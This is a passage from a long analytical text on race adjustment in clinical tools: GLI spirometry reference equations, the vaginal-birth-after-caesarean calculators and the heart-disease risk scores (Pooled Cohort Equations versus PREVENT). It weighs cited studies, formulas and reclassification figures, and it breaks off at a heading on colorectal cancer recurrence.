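The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group of lung researchers, produced both references now in dispute. GLI-2012 has separate equations for white people, African Americans, northeast Asians and southeast Asians, and an average of the four for everyone else. GLI-Global, which the American and European specialist societies now endorse, comes from the same data but takes only age, sex and height as inputs.

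Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015), a guide for makers of spirometers, includes the formula for a man's expected FEV1. For white and African American men it is:

expected FEV1 = exp(−10.3420 + 2.2196 × ln(height) + 0.0574 × ln(age) − 0.1589 (if African American) + age correction)

Height is in centimetres, and the age correction comes from a table. The race term multiplies the result by 0.853, so the predicted value for a Black man is about 15% lower than for a white man of the same age and height.

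*Towards a Race-Neutral System of Pulmonary Function Test Results Interpretation* (Baugh, Adegunsoye and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical Black firefighter who is 50 years old, 165 cm tall and short of breath. His FEV1 is 2.26 litres. His expected FEV1 is 2.84 litres, but it would be 3.33 litres if his record described him as white.

| Reference | Expected FEV1 | His reading as a share of it | z-score | Result |
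|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-2012, recorded as Black | 2.84 litres | 80% | −1.37 | Normal |
| GLI-Global | About 3.1 litres | 73% | −1.79 | Abnormal |
| GLI-2012, recorded as white | 3.33 litres | 68% | −2.36 | Abnormal |

In the story, the abnormal result leads to more tests, which reveal sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and treatment helps. But Baugh and colleagues chose that ending, and a healthy man with the same reading would have had the same tests without benefit.

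White patients near the cutoff move the other way. A white man of the same age and height who blew 2.5 litres would be at 75% of the predicted value and abnormal under GLI-2012, but at about 81% and normal under GLI-Global.

### Correcting a measurement and setting a norm

The kidney equation used race to correct an estimate, but in the firefighter's case both sides accept the 2.26 litres and disagree about whom to compare him with. By the z-scores above, about 9% of healthy Black men of his age and height would blow less than he does, compared with about 4% of the mixed population behind GLI-Global and 1% of healthy white men. These figures can all be true because they describe different groups, and they don't measure the chance that he is ill.

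Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, make a statistical case for keeping race in spirometry equations. They fitted equations to 3,771 patients with normal readings at a Californian medical centre. The equations with race fitted better, although race explained at most 4% of the variation. They also report that 45% of the Black patients whom a race-neutral equation flagged for obstruction were false alarms. But their benchmark was an equation that included race, so "false" here means only that the two equations disagreed. With the benchmark reversed, the same disagreements would count as errors by the race-specific equation. The better fit shows that race helps to predict what apparently healthy people blow, but not whether the lower values predicted for Black patients are themselves healthy.

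Setting a norm also means choosing whose data to include. Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Ethnic Reference Values for Spirometry for the 3–95 Year Age Range*, started with 160,330 records and used 74,187. They dropped 63,031 because French law forbids recording ethnicity, and they left out India and Pakistan because the data sets from those countries were inconsistent with each other. Of the remaining people, 57,395 were labelled Caucasian, a group that included Mexican Americans and Algerians. Only 3,545 were African American, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa.

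GLI-Global reweights these people so that the four groups count equally, so one African American counts about as much as 16 people from the Caucasian group. No country has this mixture of people. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that "race neutral" describes how a laboratory selects the equation, and that the equation is a composite of the race-specific ones.

The weighting also has odd effects. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* that people of European ancestry, who have the largest predicted volumes, dominate the data for young children and old people. GLI-Global applies the same weights at every age, so its predictions shift as the mix of ancestries in the data changes. It predicts a larger FVC for women over 78 than any of the four GLI-2012 equations does. Graham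 and colleagues prefer the plain average of the four, which GLI-2012 already provides and which doesn't require a patient's race either.

### Where the adjustment came from

According to Baugh and colleagues, the monograph that first argued for racially distinct lung function also contained religious references, advocacy for slavery and speculation about the metabolism of owls. Laboratories later multiplied the expected value by a fixed factor, 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients (Ekström and Mannino, 2022, *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*). GLI-2012 replaced these factors with equations fitted to each group, but its expected values for African Americans were still 10–15% below those for white people.

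The adjustment could benefit Black people. Screening tests once kept some Black workers out of the cotton industry, and a lower expected value makes such a test easier to pass.

### Why the averages differ

Black Americans have lower average lung function readings than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Whether a norm should allow for this difference depends on its cause.

Body shape is the most innocent explanation for the gap in lung function between racial groups. Two people of equal height can have trunks of different lengths, and a shorter trunk holds smaller lungs without anything being wrong with them. If that accounts for the gap, race is a proxy for trunk length, and a laboratory could measure the trunk instead. An expert answer from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI) attributes 35–40% of the gap in expected FEV1 to the ratio of trunk length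 to leg length. In *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) tested sitting height as a predictor in 6,984 people from a national health survey. It made the predictions slightly more precise but didn't explain the differences between groups. Body shape probably explains part of the gap, but on this evidence not most of it.

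If childhood conditions cause the gap, it is a sign of harm. A New York City presentation on the American Thoracic Society's position lists premature birth, infections, poor nutrition, second-hand smoke, air pollution and stress among the early influences on lung function. Poverty makes several of these more likely. An adult who grew up beside a highway, never smoked and has no diagnosis may count as healthy in a reference sample, yet have smaller lungs than they would have had in cleaner air. When a separate norm is built from such people, the damage counts as normal.

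Even then, a doctor might find the lower norm useful. *Geographical variation in lung function* (2024), which draws on an international survey of lung disease, acknowledges that separate standards hide real disadvantage. But a doctor looking for a new disease has to distinguish it from the effects of disadvantage shared by the whole local population, so the local average matters. The same adult could reasonably count as normal when a doctor is checking for a recent problem, and as impaired when the doctor is assessing how much lung function they have lost over a lifetime.

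Genetic ancestry also contributes, and some of that difference may be harmless, but recorded race is a poor guide to ancestry. Nirav Bhakta, who worked on the thoracic society's statement, told UCSF Health that each racial group varies so much that race-specific equations give "an illusion of precision". Williams's defence of the kidney adjustment applies here too, since a crude predictor can still improve predictions on average. But nobody has separated the causes well enough to know how much of the 15% is harmless.

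### Whether lower readings go with worse health

Without a benchmark, researchers can still test which reference agrees better with illness detected in another way. The most direct evidence comes from CT scans. I.M. Matters (2022), a newsletter for internists, reports a study that looked for emphysema, the destruction of the lungs' air sacs, in people whose race-specific readings were normal. The scans showed it in 15.5% of the Black men and 4.0% of the white men. Among men whose FEV1 was 100% to 120% of the expected value, the figures were 13.9% and 2.2%. Race-neutral equations narrowed the gap among men and closed it among women. The scans and breathing tests took place at different times, but a difference this large is hard to explain if the race-specific norm only adjusts for body shape.

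In the United States, Black and white people with the same vital capacity for their age, sex and height have about the same risk of death. Supporters of the race-neutral reference infer that Black Americans' lower readings are not harmless. I.M. Matters' scans support this inference. But Black Americans also die earlier for reasons unrelated to their lungs, so the mortality comparison could hide a harmless difference in lung size.

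In 2024 a team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School published the most comprehensive comparison of the two references, using data on 369,077 people from American health surveys, a heart study, UK Biobank and the US lung transplant registry. The team compared the references' C statistics for a range of outcomes.

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.634 | 0.632 |
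| Lung problem that limits activity | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| Overnight hospital stay in the past year | 0.573 | 0.584 |
| New COPD within 10 years | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Death from chronic lung disease within 30 years | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Death within 45 days on the transplant list | 0.573 | 0.564 |

Neither reference is clearly the better predictor, since the differences across all the outcomes ranged from 0.008 in favour of GLI-2012 to 0.011 in favour of GLI-Global.

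Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic, because switching references shifts the scores of people of the same race together and leaves their order nearly unchanged. The COPD result comes from UK Biobank, where 95% of participants were white, so the two references were almost certain to agree. The American surveys are a fairer test because they included many more Black and Hispanic people, and the differences there were also tiny.

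The C statistic also does not account for where the decision threshold is set. At the usual lower limit of normal, GLI-Global generally flagged more Black participants, both among those who had or later developed an illness and among those who did not. It generally flagged fewer white and Hispanic participants in both categories. The choice of reference therefore affects the balance of missed cases and false positives in each group.

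### Who would be reclassified

The same team projected the effects of switching everyone in the United States from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global. About 12.5 million people would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The severity grade would change for 2.05 million people with COPD, and 8.16 million adults would get a different rating on the medical scale that guides compensation for work-related impairment.

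| Projected net change | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low volumes without obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Too low a reading for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Military disability compensation per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

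The changes in military compensation would affect 413,000 veterans. Of the 216,000 Black veterans who would gain, most would receive either about $2,000 or about $4,100 more a year, and 2.9% would receive $27,600 more. About 150,000 white veterans would lose up to $4,110 each.

The direction of this transfer is probably right, but the real amount would be much smaller. The Department of Veterans Affairs compensates disabilities that it has linked to military service, whereas the projection applied its payment schedule to the reading of every veteran in the survey. If $1.10 billion is a 17.1% increase for Black veterans and $0.52 billion is a 1.15% cut for white veterans, the projection assumes that the two groups together receive about $52 billion a year before the change. That is roughly half of all the department's disability compensation, yet lung conditions make up less than 5% of the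 disabilities it recognises.

The firefighting figures have a similar problem. They cover all adults who have worked around dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department, and the country has only about a million active firefighters.

The team recalculated the lung transplant waiting list for 2020, when lung volume still affected priority. On average, Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places, with an expected wait about four days shorter, while white and Hispanic candidates would have moved down four places, with an expected wait about one day longer. The current allocation score doesn't use spirometry, so a switch now could affect who gets onto the list but not how candidates are ranked.

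### Old tests under the new reference

The thoracic society recommended GLI-Global in April 2023, and some hospital coalitions have since adopted it. Two later studies use it to rescore real patients' tests that doctors had originally read with the older references, so they show how many labels change but not whether the new labels lead to better care.

Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rescored the lung function tests of 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital with race-neutral coefficients, in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*. Of the Black patients, 19.2% went from normal to abnormal on at least one of the two volumes, and 15.0% of the white patients went from abnormal to normal. These changes affected 190 Black patients and 3,348 white patients, because most of the hospital's patients were white.

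The researchers then looked at how fast the patients' lung function declined, on the theory that diseased lungs get worse faster. FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year in Black patients newly labeled abnormal, 1.89% in those labeled abnormal under both references and 1.59% in those labeled normal under both. This order would be expected if GLI-Global had found real disease, but only 110 Black patients had a newly abnormal FEV1, the differences were not statistically significant, and the FVC results showed no such pattern. The paper's summary states that these patients had accelerated decline, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

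In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) rescored 7,877 tests from 2017 to 2024 from a single laboratory at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, where 89% of the patients in the second study were Black. With the change, the share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, while the share of white patients fell from 48.0% to 38.0%.

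The hospital also switched references for total lung capacity, which includes the air that a person can't breathe out. The share of Black patients with an abnormal result rose from 6.7% to 40.8%. Much of this rise may be an artefact. The old reference for men dated from 1964, and the laboratory had lowered it by 12% for Black patients. The new one takes no account of race, but its developers used data only from white people, so a laboratory that adopts it compares every patient with a white norm. Russell and colleagues warn that it is not race-neutral in the way GLI-Global is.

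### Jobs, compensation and surgery

A low reading helps someone seeking treatment or compensation and hurts someone seeking a job or an operation. Baugh and colleagues illustrate this with three more invented Black men, each with a reading close to a cutoff.

| Patient | Cutoff | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 22 applying to be a firefighter | FEV1 above 70% of expected | 77% | 69% | His job offer goes on hold |
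| Firefighter of 60 too breathless to work | FEV1 below 80% | 84% | 78% | He qualifies for disability |
| Man of 62 with early lung cancer | FEV1 of at least 30% after surgery | 31% | 29% | His surgeon orders more tests |

Surgeons worry most about the cancer case, because removing the tumour may cure the patient. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend the operation for Black patients when they used a race-neutral equation to interpret lung function. Black patients with lung cancer already receive surgery less often than white patients. But if the old reference made Black patients' lungs look healthier than they were, some had operations that were riskier than anyone realised. Which effect is larger depends on how well FEV1 predicts death and complications after surgery, and surgeons have been getting acceptable results in patients whose readings they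 would once have considered too low.

In the invented cases, the applicant gets the job and the patient gets the operation because of an exercise test. Real applicants and patients may not get such a test, particularly if an employer or insurer treats the cutoff as final. GLI urges users to consider a person's symptoms and medical history before making clinical, employment or insurance decisions with GLI-Global. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) go further and call on lung specialists to re-evaluate decisions that depend on thresholds. Stanojevic helped develop GLI-2012.

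Many of these decisions could depend less on a population norm. A fire department can test whether an applicant can work in breathing apparatus, and a surgeon can measure how a patient's heart and lungs cope with hard exercise. If a patient with a new cough had spirometry years ago, a fall in litres from that reading is better evidence of disease than a comparison with other people of any race.

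## Birth after a caesarean: a calculator that did not need race

Removing race from the creatinine equation widened the gap between its errors for Black patients and for other patients, and in lung testing no outside measurement could settle which reference was right. The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean looks like an easier case, because its C statistic stayed at 0.75 when its developers removed race in 2021, and because it is easy to observe whether a woman gives birth vaginally or has another caesarean. But a doctor who sees a low prediction may advise her not to try for a vaginal birth, in which case nobody can check whether the prediction was right.

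### Trying for a vaginal birth

A pregnant woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth, which obstetricians call a trial of labour. If the trial succeeds, she avoids surgery, recovers faster and faces fewer complications in later pregnancies. If it fails, she has an unplanned caesarean, which is more dangerous than a planned one. *Examining the Impact of the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Risk Calculator Estimation* (Jeffries, Falcone-Wharton and colleagues, 2019) lists infection, heavy bleeding, hysterectomy and rupture of the uterus among the added risks.

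About three-quarters of American women who attempt labour after a caesarean give birth vaginally, but most women who have had a caesarean never attempt it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' guideline, *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, leaves the final decision to the patient after counselling.

The risks of each kind of birth may differ by race. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* (2025) found that Black and Latina women had severe complications more often after a planned caesarean than after a vaginal birth, while white women's rates were similar for both. This seems to favour a trial of labour for Black and Latina women, but a trial can end in an unplanned caesarean, and Black women who had one had the highest estimated rate of any group. A woman's chance of a vaginal birth therefore matters a great deal to the decision.

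### One patient and two formulas

The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of research hospitals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, published its first calculator in 2007. William Grobman led the work. The calculator adds up a score, x:

x = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI + 0.888 (if any previous vaginal birth) + 1.003 (if one since the caesarean) − 0.632 (if the reason for the caesarean could recur) − 0.671 (if Black) − 0.680 (if Hispanic)

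BMI is body mass index before pregnancy, and the predicted chance of a vaginal birth is 1/(1 + e^−x). Either race term roughly halves the odds.

Darshali Vyas, who later led the 2020 catalogue of race-adjusted tools, was a medical student when she co-wrote a critique of these terms in 2019. Consumer Reports dates the public resistance to the calculator from that paper. The network published a replacement in 2021, whose formula appears in Medical Algorithms' *model of grobman et al for predicting vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*:

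x = −5.952 − 0.023 × age − 0.024 × weight + 0.056 × height − 0.597 (if labour had stopped progressing before the caesarean) + 0.868 (if vaginal births only before the caesarean) or 1.869 (if one since) − 0.966 (if treated for chronic high blood pressure)

Weight is in kilograms and height in centimetres. Suppose a 30-year-old woman is 165 cm tall, weighed 75 kg before pregnancy and had her only previous birth by caesarean because the baby was breech. If she is white, her x under the 2007 formula is 3.766 − 1.170 − 1.653 = 0.943, which gives a 72% chance of a vaginal birth. If she is Black, x falls to 0.272 and the chance to 57%.

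| Predicted chance of a vaginal birth | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 calculator | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| 2021 calculator | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2021 calculator, if she takes medicine for chronic high blood pressure | 46% | 46% | 46% |

The 15 points could determine whether she was offered a trial of labour, because some hospitals offered one only to women who scored above about 60%. The usual justification for this cutoff was a finding from the MFMU Network that women who attempted labour with scores below 60% had twice the complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean.

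When the network removed race from the formula, it added high blood pressure, which the 2007 version did not include. As a result, the score for a Black woman who takes medicine for high blood pressure fell from 57% to 46%. Chronic high blood pressure is more common among Black Americans, and *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, a toolkit from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), lists it with BMI as an input that could reintroduce bias.

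Treated high blood pressure is a poor proxy for race, though. Most Black women of childbearing age don't take medicine for blood pressure, and their scores rise under the new formula. A doctor can also check the diagnosis and explain why it might matter, for instance because high blood pressure often leads doctors to induce labour early. The developers kept the variables that remained statistically significant from a longer list, so the term shows that treated women in the data were less likely to give birth vaginally, but not how much of the difference came from the condition and how much from the way doctors managed it.

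### What the equal C statistics leave open

The network built the new calculator from data in its Cesarean Registry, which covers births from 1999 to 2002. The analysis included 11,687 women with one previous caesarean who had a trial of labour at term, and 74% of them gave birth vaginally. The developers split the records at random, then used one half to choose the variables and the other to test the model. Predicted and actual rates agreed closely, and the C statistic in the full data set was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.77), the same as the old calculator's.

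Removing the race term did not lower the C statistic, even though the term halved the odds, because other inputs do far more to rank women. A vaginal birth since the caesarean, for example, multiplies the odds by 6.5. The new formula also gained information from height and blood pressure. Race added little to the ranking once the calculator had these inputs.

Equal C statistics don't show that the new predictions are right within each group. The old model had a separate term for each group, so its average prediction for Black women had to match their success rate in the data used to fit it, but the new model doesn't have this constraint. If Black women in the registry succeeded less often than white women with the same inputs, the new calculator overestimates the chance of success for Black women and slightly underestimates it for white women, even if it is well calibrated overall.

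The old race terms fitted the registry but seem to have been too large for patients at other hospitals, much as the kidney factor failed outside the United States. In 2023, *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* tested both calculators at an urban medical centre and found that the 2007 version underestimated success among Black and Hispanic patients.

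*Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, a briefing by Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues for New York City's health department, cites a study of 302 women who attempted labour. Among those who gave birth vaginally, about 44% of the Black and Hispanic women would have had an unfavourable score with race in the formula, compared with 12% and 10% without it. But these figures leave out the women whose attempts failed. A useless calculator that gave every woman a 95% chance of success would also produce no unfavourable scores among the women who succeeded.

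National figures raise a separate doubt about the Hispanic term. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports that trials of labour succeeded for 77.2% of white, 75.0% of Hispanic, 71.0% of Asian and 67.0% of Black people. The odds of success were therefore about 0.6 times the white figure for Black people and about 0.9 times for Hispanic people, whereas the 2007 formula multiplied the odds by about 0.5 for both groups. These raw rates show little of the gap that the Hispanic term was supposed to describe, although Hispanic women may have had other advantages, such as more previous vaginal births.

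### How a prediction can help to make itself true

Bervell and colleagues warn that using race in the calculator can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A Black woman gets a lower score, her doctor advises against labour, and she has a caesarean. If developers later count that caesarean as evidence that Black women rarely give birth vaginally, the next calculator will give Black women low scores too.

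The last step did not happen with the MFMU calculators. The network's web page *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* explains that the data include only women who had a trial of labour, so a scheduled caesarean never counts as a failure. Both the first calculator and the 2021 version also use a registry of births that took place years before the first calculator existed, so its predictions can't have influenced them.

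Doctors' expectations could still have shaped those records. During labour, doctors decide when to stop waiting and operate. If doctors in 1999 expected Black women's labours to fail, they may have operated on these women sooner, and the registry would have recorded a failed trial each time. The race term would then partly reflect the doctors' behaviour. A low score could also lead doctors to operate sooner today, and those failures would enter any new data set.

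Direct evidence for this is thin. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025) looked at the recorded reasons for failed trials of labour in one American health system. The category "maternal status", which includes exhaustion and a patient's wish to stop, was more common among Black patients than white patients. Those two reasons leave room for judgement, but the category also included rupture of the uterus, an emergency that leaves little choice. It contained only 11 women, five of them Black.

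A low score can prevent the collection of evidence that would prove it wrong. If a woman with a predicted 25% chance of vaginal birth schedules a caesarean, nobody finds out whether she was among the one in four who would have succeeded. Hospitals that enforce a cutoff produce hardly any evidence about the women below it.

### Whether low scores kept women from trying

The best evidence for the first step, from a low score to discouragement, comes from interviews. *Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four American sites in 2019 and 2020, along with recordings of 14 prenatal visits. At one site, a clinician said the policy was a caesarean for anyone who scored below 63%. One site that used cutoffs set up a project to identify clinicians who might be wrongly supporting low-scoring women, and changed its record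 system so that clinicians had to file each patient by score.

A Black patient with a score of 25% recalled that when she asked about a vaginal birth, her obstetrician immediately proposed scheduling a caesarean. She heard that her weight, age and race had counted against her only after she pressed for reasons. Another Black patient scored 12%, found an obstetrician who supported her, and gave birth vaginally. A third woman had a Hispanic mother and a white father. Her doctor asked, "Are you sure? Because you look White." She scored 40% as Hispanic and 56% as white, so a 63% rule would have excluded her either way.

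Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the calculator led to fewer attempts at vaginal birth among minority patients. Their interviews show convincingly how that could happen and that some women met resistance. But the researchers chose patients to cover a range of scores and had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how many attempts the calculator prevented.

Surveys suggest the practice was fairly widespread. Thornton, Liese and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,305 American midwives in *Calculators Estimating the Likelihood of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. About 40% had to use the scores in counselling, and more than one in five said scores were used to discourage or prohibit labour. The calculator's developers advise against cutoffs. More than twice as many practices used the scores to discourage labour as to encourage it.

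Jeffries and colleagues tested whether the calculator's score changes a doctor's advice. They gave 85 clinicians at a meeting in Indiana five case descriptions, then the score for each case, in a different order and without the description. The clinicians didn't know that the scores belonged to the same cases.

| Calculator's score | Would recommend labour from the description | Would recommend labour from the score |
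|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 42% | 4% |
| 38.2% | 61% | 21% |
| 56.9% | 85% | 67% |
| 77.9% | 93% | 93% |
| 96.6% | 89% | 95% |

When clinicians saw only the score, 67% supported labour at a score of 56.9%, and 21% did at a score of 38.2%. The race terms could lower a score by up to 17 points, nearly the difference between those two scores. However, the cases were hypothetical, and more than half the clinicians would still have agreed to labour at a score of 18.7% if the patient asked for it.

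Discouraging some trials can be good care. *Quality Initiative to Reduce Failed Trial of Labor after Cesarean* (2022) describes a hospital that built the scores into its counselling. Doctors induced labour in 5% of patients with scores below 60%, down from 17%, and the share of trials that failed dropped from 33% to 22%. The share of all eligible patients who gave birth vaginally barely changed, from 32% to 34%. Some of the improvement may reflect easier cases, since fewer of the later patients had a history of stalled labour. But the calculator seems to have worked as intended, helping the hospital avoid some failed trials without reducing vaginal births overall. We can't rule out from these totals that vaginal births fell among Black and Hispanic patients and rose among others.

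### After the race terms went

If the race terms had kept many Black and Hispanic women from attempting a vaginal birth, attempts should have risen in those groups after 2021. Hikade and colleagues looked for such a change in US births using an interrupted time series, the method used to evaluate the kidney waiting-time policy, and found none. For both attempts and vaginal births, the ratio of the new rate to the expected rate was between 0.99 and 1.04 overall and in each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups, and none of the ratios differed significantly from 1.

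Foley and colleagues did find that the share of eligible patients in their health system who attempted labour rose from 33% in 2017–2020 to 45% in 2021–2024.

| Attempted a trial of labour | January 2017 to January 2020 | June 2021 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 28% | 40% |
| Black | 47% | 59% |
| Hispanic | 44% | 54% |

Attempts at labour rose as much among white patients as in any other group, although the new calculator gave white patients no reason to expect better odds. Something else probably changed in these hospitals. Black patients were also much more likely than white patients to attempt labour while the old calculator was in use. They might have attempted it even more often without that calculator, since Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to prefer labour in a New York study cited by Foley and colleagues. But the figures don't fit a simple account in which the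 old calculator kept Black patients from attempting labour.

Few doctors may have relied on the calculator, which would help explain the national result. Only 21% of the clinicians in the Indiana survey had used it. According to DiMe, hospitals in a New York coalition that had chosen to work on the calculator discovered that they hardly used it, although race often influenced how their clinicians counselled patients. Removing race from the calculator could not change advice given without it. Some of the clinicians Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed had already stopped using the calculator or were entering every patient as white, which would also have reduced the effect of the official change.

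*Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* reports a survey of 125 clinicians at NewYork-Presbyterian, in which 65% used a calculator and 23% didn't know about the 2021 version. In January 2024, the commercial website Omni Calculator still ran the 2007 formula, with its ethnicity box, on a page by the physician Dominika Śmiałek.

The MFMU Network has since added a race-neutral model for women arriving at hospital to give birth, which Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Using Information at Admission for Delivery*. Both of the network's current calculators predict whether the birth will be vaginal, but a woman choosing between labour and surgery also needs to know the risk of harm to herself and the baby. In *A Novel and Modern Calculator to Predict Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery*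 (2025), Dunn and Levine used machine learning on the same registry to estimate those risks as well. Their model's C statistic for vaginal birth was 0.72, slightly below the simpler formula's. Uterine rupture will be harder to predict well because it happens in fewer than 1% of trials of labour, so even a large registry contains few cases to learn from.

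## Heart disease and colorectal cancer: the case for keeping race in risk scores

The kidney and lung equations describe a patient's current body, while a risk score forecasts an event such as a heart attack in the next ten years or the return of a cancer after surgery. Two people with the same test results can face different risks because one has less money, worse care or dirtier air. A difference in risk between racial groups can therefore be real even if all its causes are social.

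Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. The cancer came back within three years in 13.8% of the Black patients and 9.5% of the white patients. A doctor deciding how often to test for a recurrence needs to know about the higher risk, whatever its cause. The objection that race isn't biological did much to discredit the kidney factor, but it is weaker against a forecast like this. It is harder to say whether including race improves patients' care enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

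### Two calculators for heart disease

In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or a related death. The equations use age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol, and have separate versions for Black and white patients. American guidelines have recommended considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people whose risk is 7.5% or more.

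The data came from 24,626 people, of whom 4,288 were African American and the rest white, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, a 2026 review of guidelines. Patients recorded as "other" get the equations for white patients, which overestimate risk for some groups, including Asian and Hispanic people.

The American Heart Association released a race-neutral replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that it is based on data from 3.2 million people, 13% of them Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. PREVENT adds kidney function to the inputs. Doctors can also enter long-term blood sugar, urine protein and a social deprivation index based on the patient's ZIP code.

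American guidelines have adopted PREVENT piecemeal. The 2025 blood pressure guideline uses it to identify people to consider for drug treatment, but the 2026 review found that the guidelines on cholesterol and on preventing a first heart attack still endorsed the Pooled Cohort Equations. By October 2026, *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) described the older equations as being phased out.

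### An address in place of race

A deprivation index has some advantages over race. Its connection to health is easier to explain, since poor neighbourhoods tend to have worse food, air and medical care, and it raises the risk estimate for a poor white patient as well as a poor Black one. But it is also a proxy feature. Everyone in a ZIP code gets the same score, including a surgeon who has just moved there, and a current address is weak evidence of where someone grew up.

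Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how far the index can replace race as a predictor, in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*. They calculated both risk scores for 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville. Adding the index lowered PREVENT scores only for patients who weren't Black, so it preserved some of the difference that the race-specific equations had shown. But the switch to PREVENT still lowered Black patients' scores the most. Wright and colleagues also cite a long-running study of heart disease in which adjusting for socioeconomic status narrowed but did not close the gap in death rates between Black and white participants.

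British developers used both kinds of information. The QRISK calculator included a measure of area deprivation from its launch in 2007, its successor added self-identified ethnicity a year later, and the current version keeps both. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* points out that American developers fitted the version of PREVENT with the index to a smaller subset of their data.

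### Better forecasts and fewer statins

PREVENT is better calibrated than the Pooled Cohort Equations, which it replaces. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two in 298,276 patients. Their C statistics were similar, but the Pooled Cohort Equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed rates in most. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, also found PREVENT better calibrated in a sample representative of the US population, though they tested it only on deaths.

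Correcting an overestimate means fewer people reach the treatment threshold. In Nashville the average predicted ten-year risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6%. Among the 36,430 patients not already on a statin, the number who qualified for one fell from 9,541 to 2,079. Some cardiologists have proposed lowering the threshold to between 3% and 5% to compensate, so Wright and colleagues tested that too.

| Patients not on a statin | Change in number eligible, PREVENT at 7.5% | Change in number eligible, PREVENT at 3% |
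|---|---|---|
| All | 78.2% fewer | 27.5% more |
| Women | 82.6% fewer | 53.7% more |
| Aged 40–49 | 97.8% fewer | 11.5% fewer |
| Black | 81.2% fewer | 4.7% fewer |

At the 7.5% threshold, Black patients lose eligibility only slightly more often than everyone else. At 3%, the gap is much wider, because the number of eligible white patients rises by 32.7% while the number of eligible Black patients falls. The ratio of eligible Black patients to eligible white patients would be about 28% lower under PREVENT than under the old equations.

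Black patients in the United States already take statins less often than white patients who qualify for them, so their loss of eligibility looks like a harm of removing race, though it may partly be a correction. Horsfall and colleagues describe a 2018 revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations, based on more diverse data, that predicted risk better, especially for Black Americans, and narrowed the difference in statin recommendations between Black and white patients. Some of the gap in the 2013 version probably came from limited data. PREVENT changed the data, the inputs and the treatment of race at the same time, and Wright and colleagues didn't follow their patients to see who had a heart attack. So we can't tell from their results how much of the change came from dropping race, or whether the Black patients who lost eligibility would have benefited from a statin.

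Earlier researchers projected about 107,000 additional heart attacks over ten years, among patients of every race, if doctors used PREVENT to guide prescribing of both statins and blood pressure drugs without lowering the threshold. The threshold makes a far bigger difference than the race term. Lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 3% would raise the number of eligible patients in Nashville from 2,079 to about 12,200.

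### Missed recurrences of colorectal cancer

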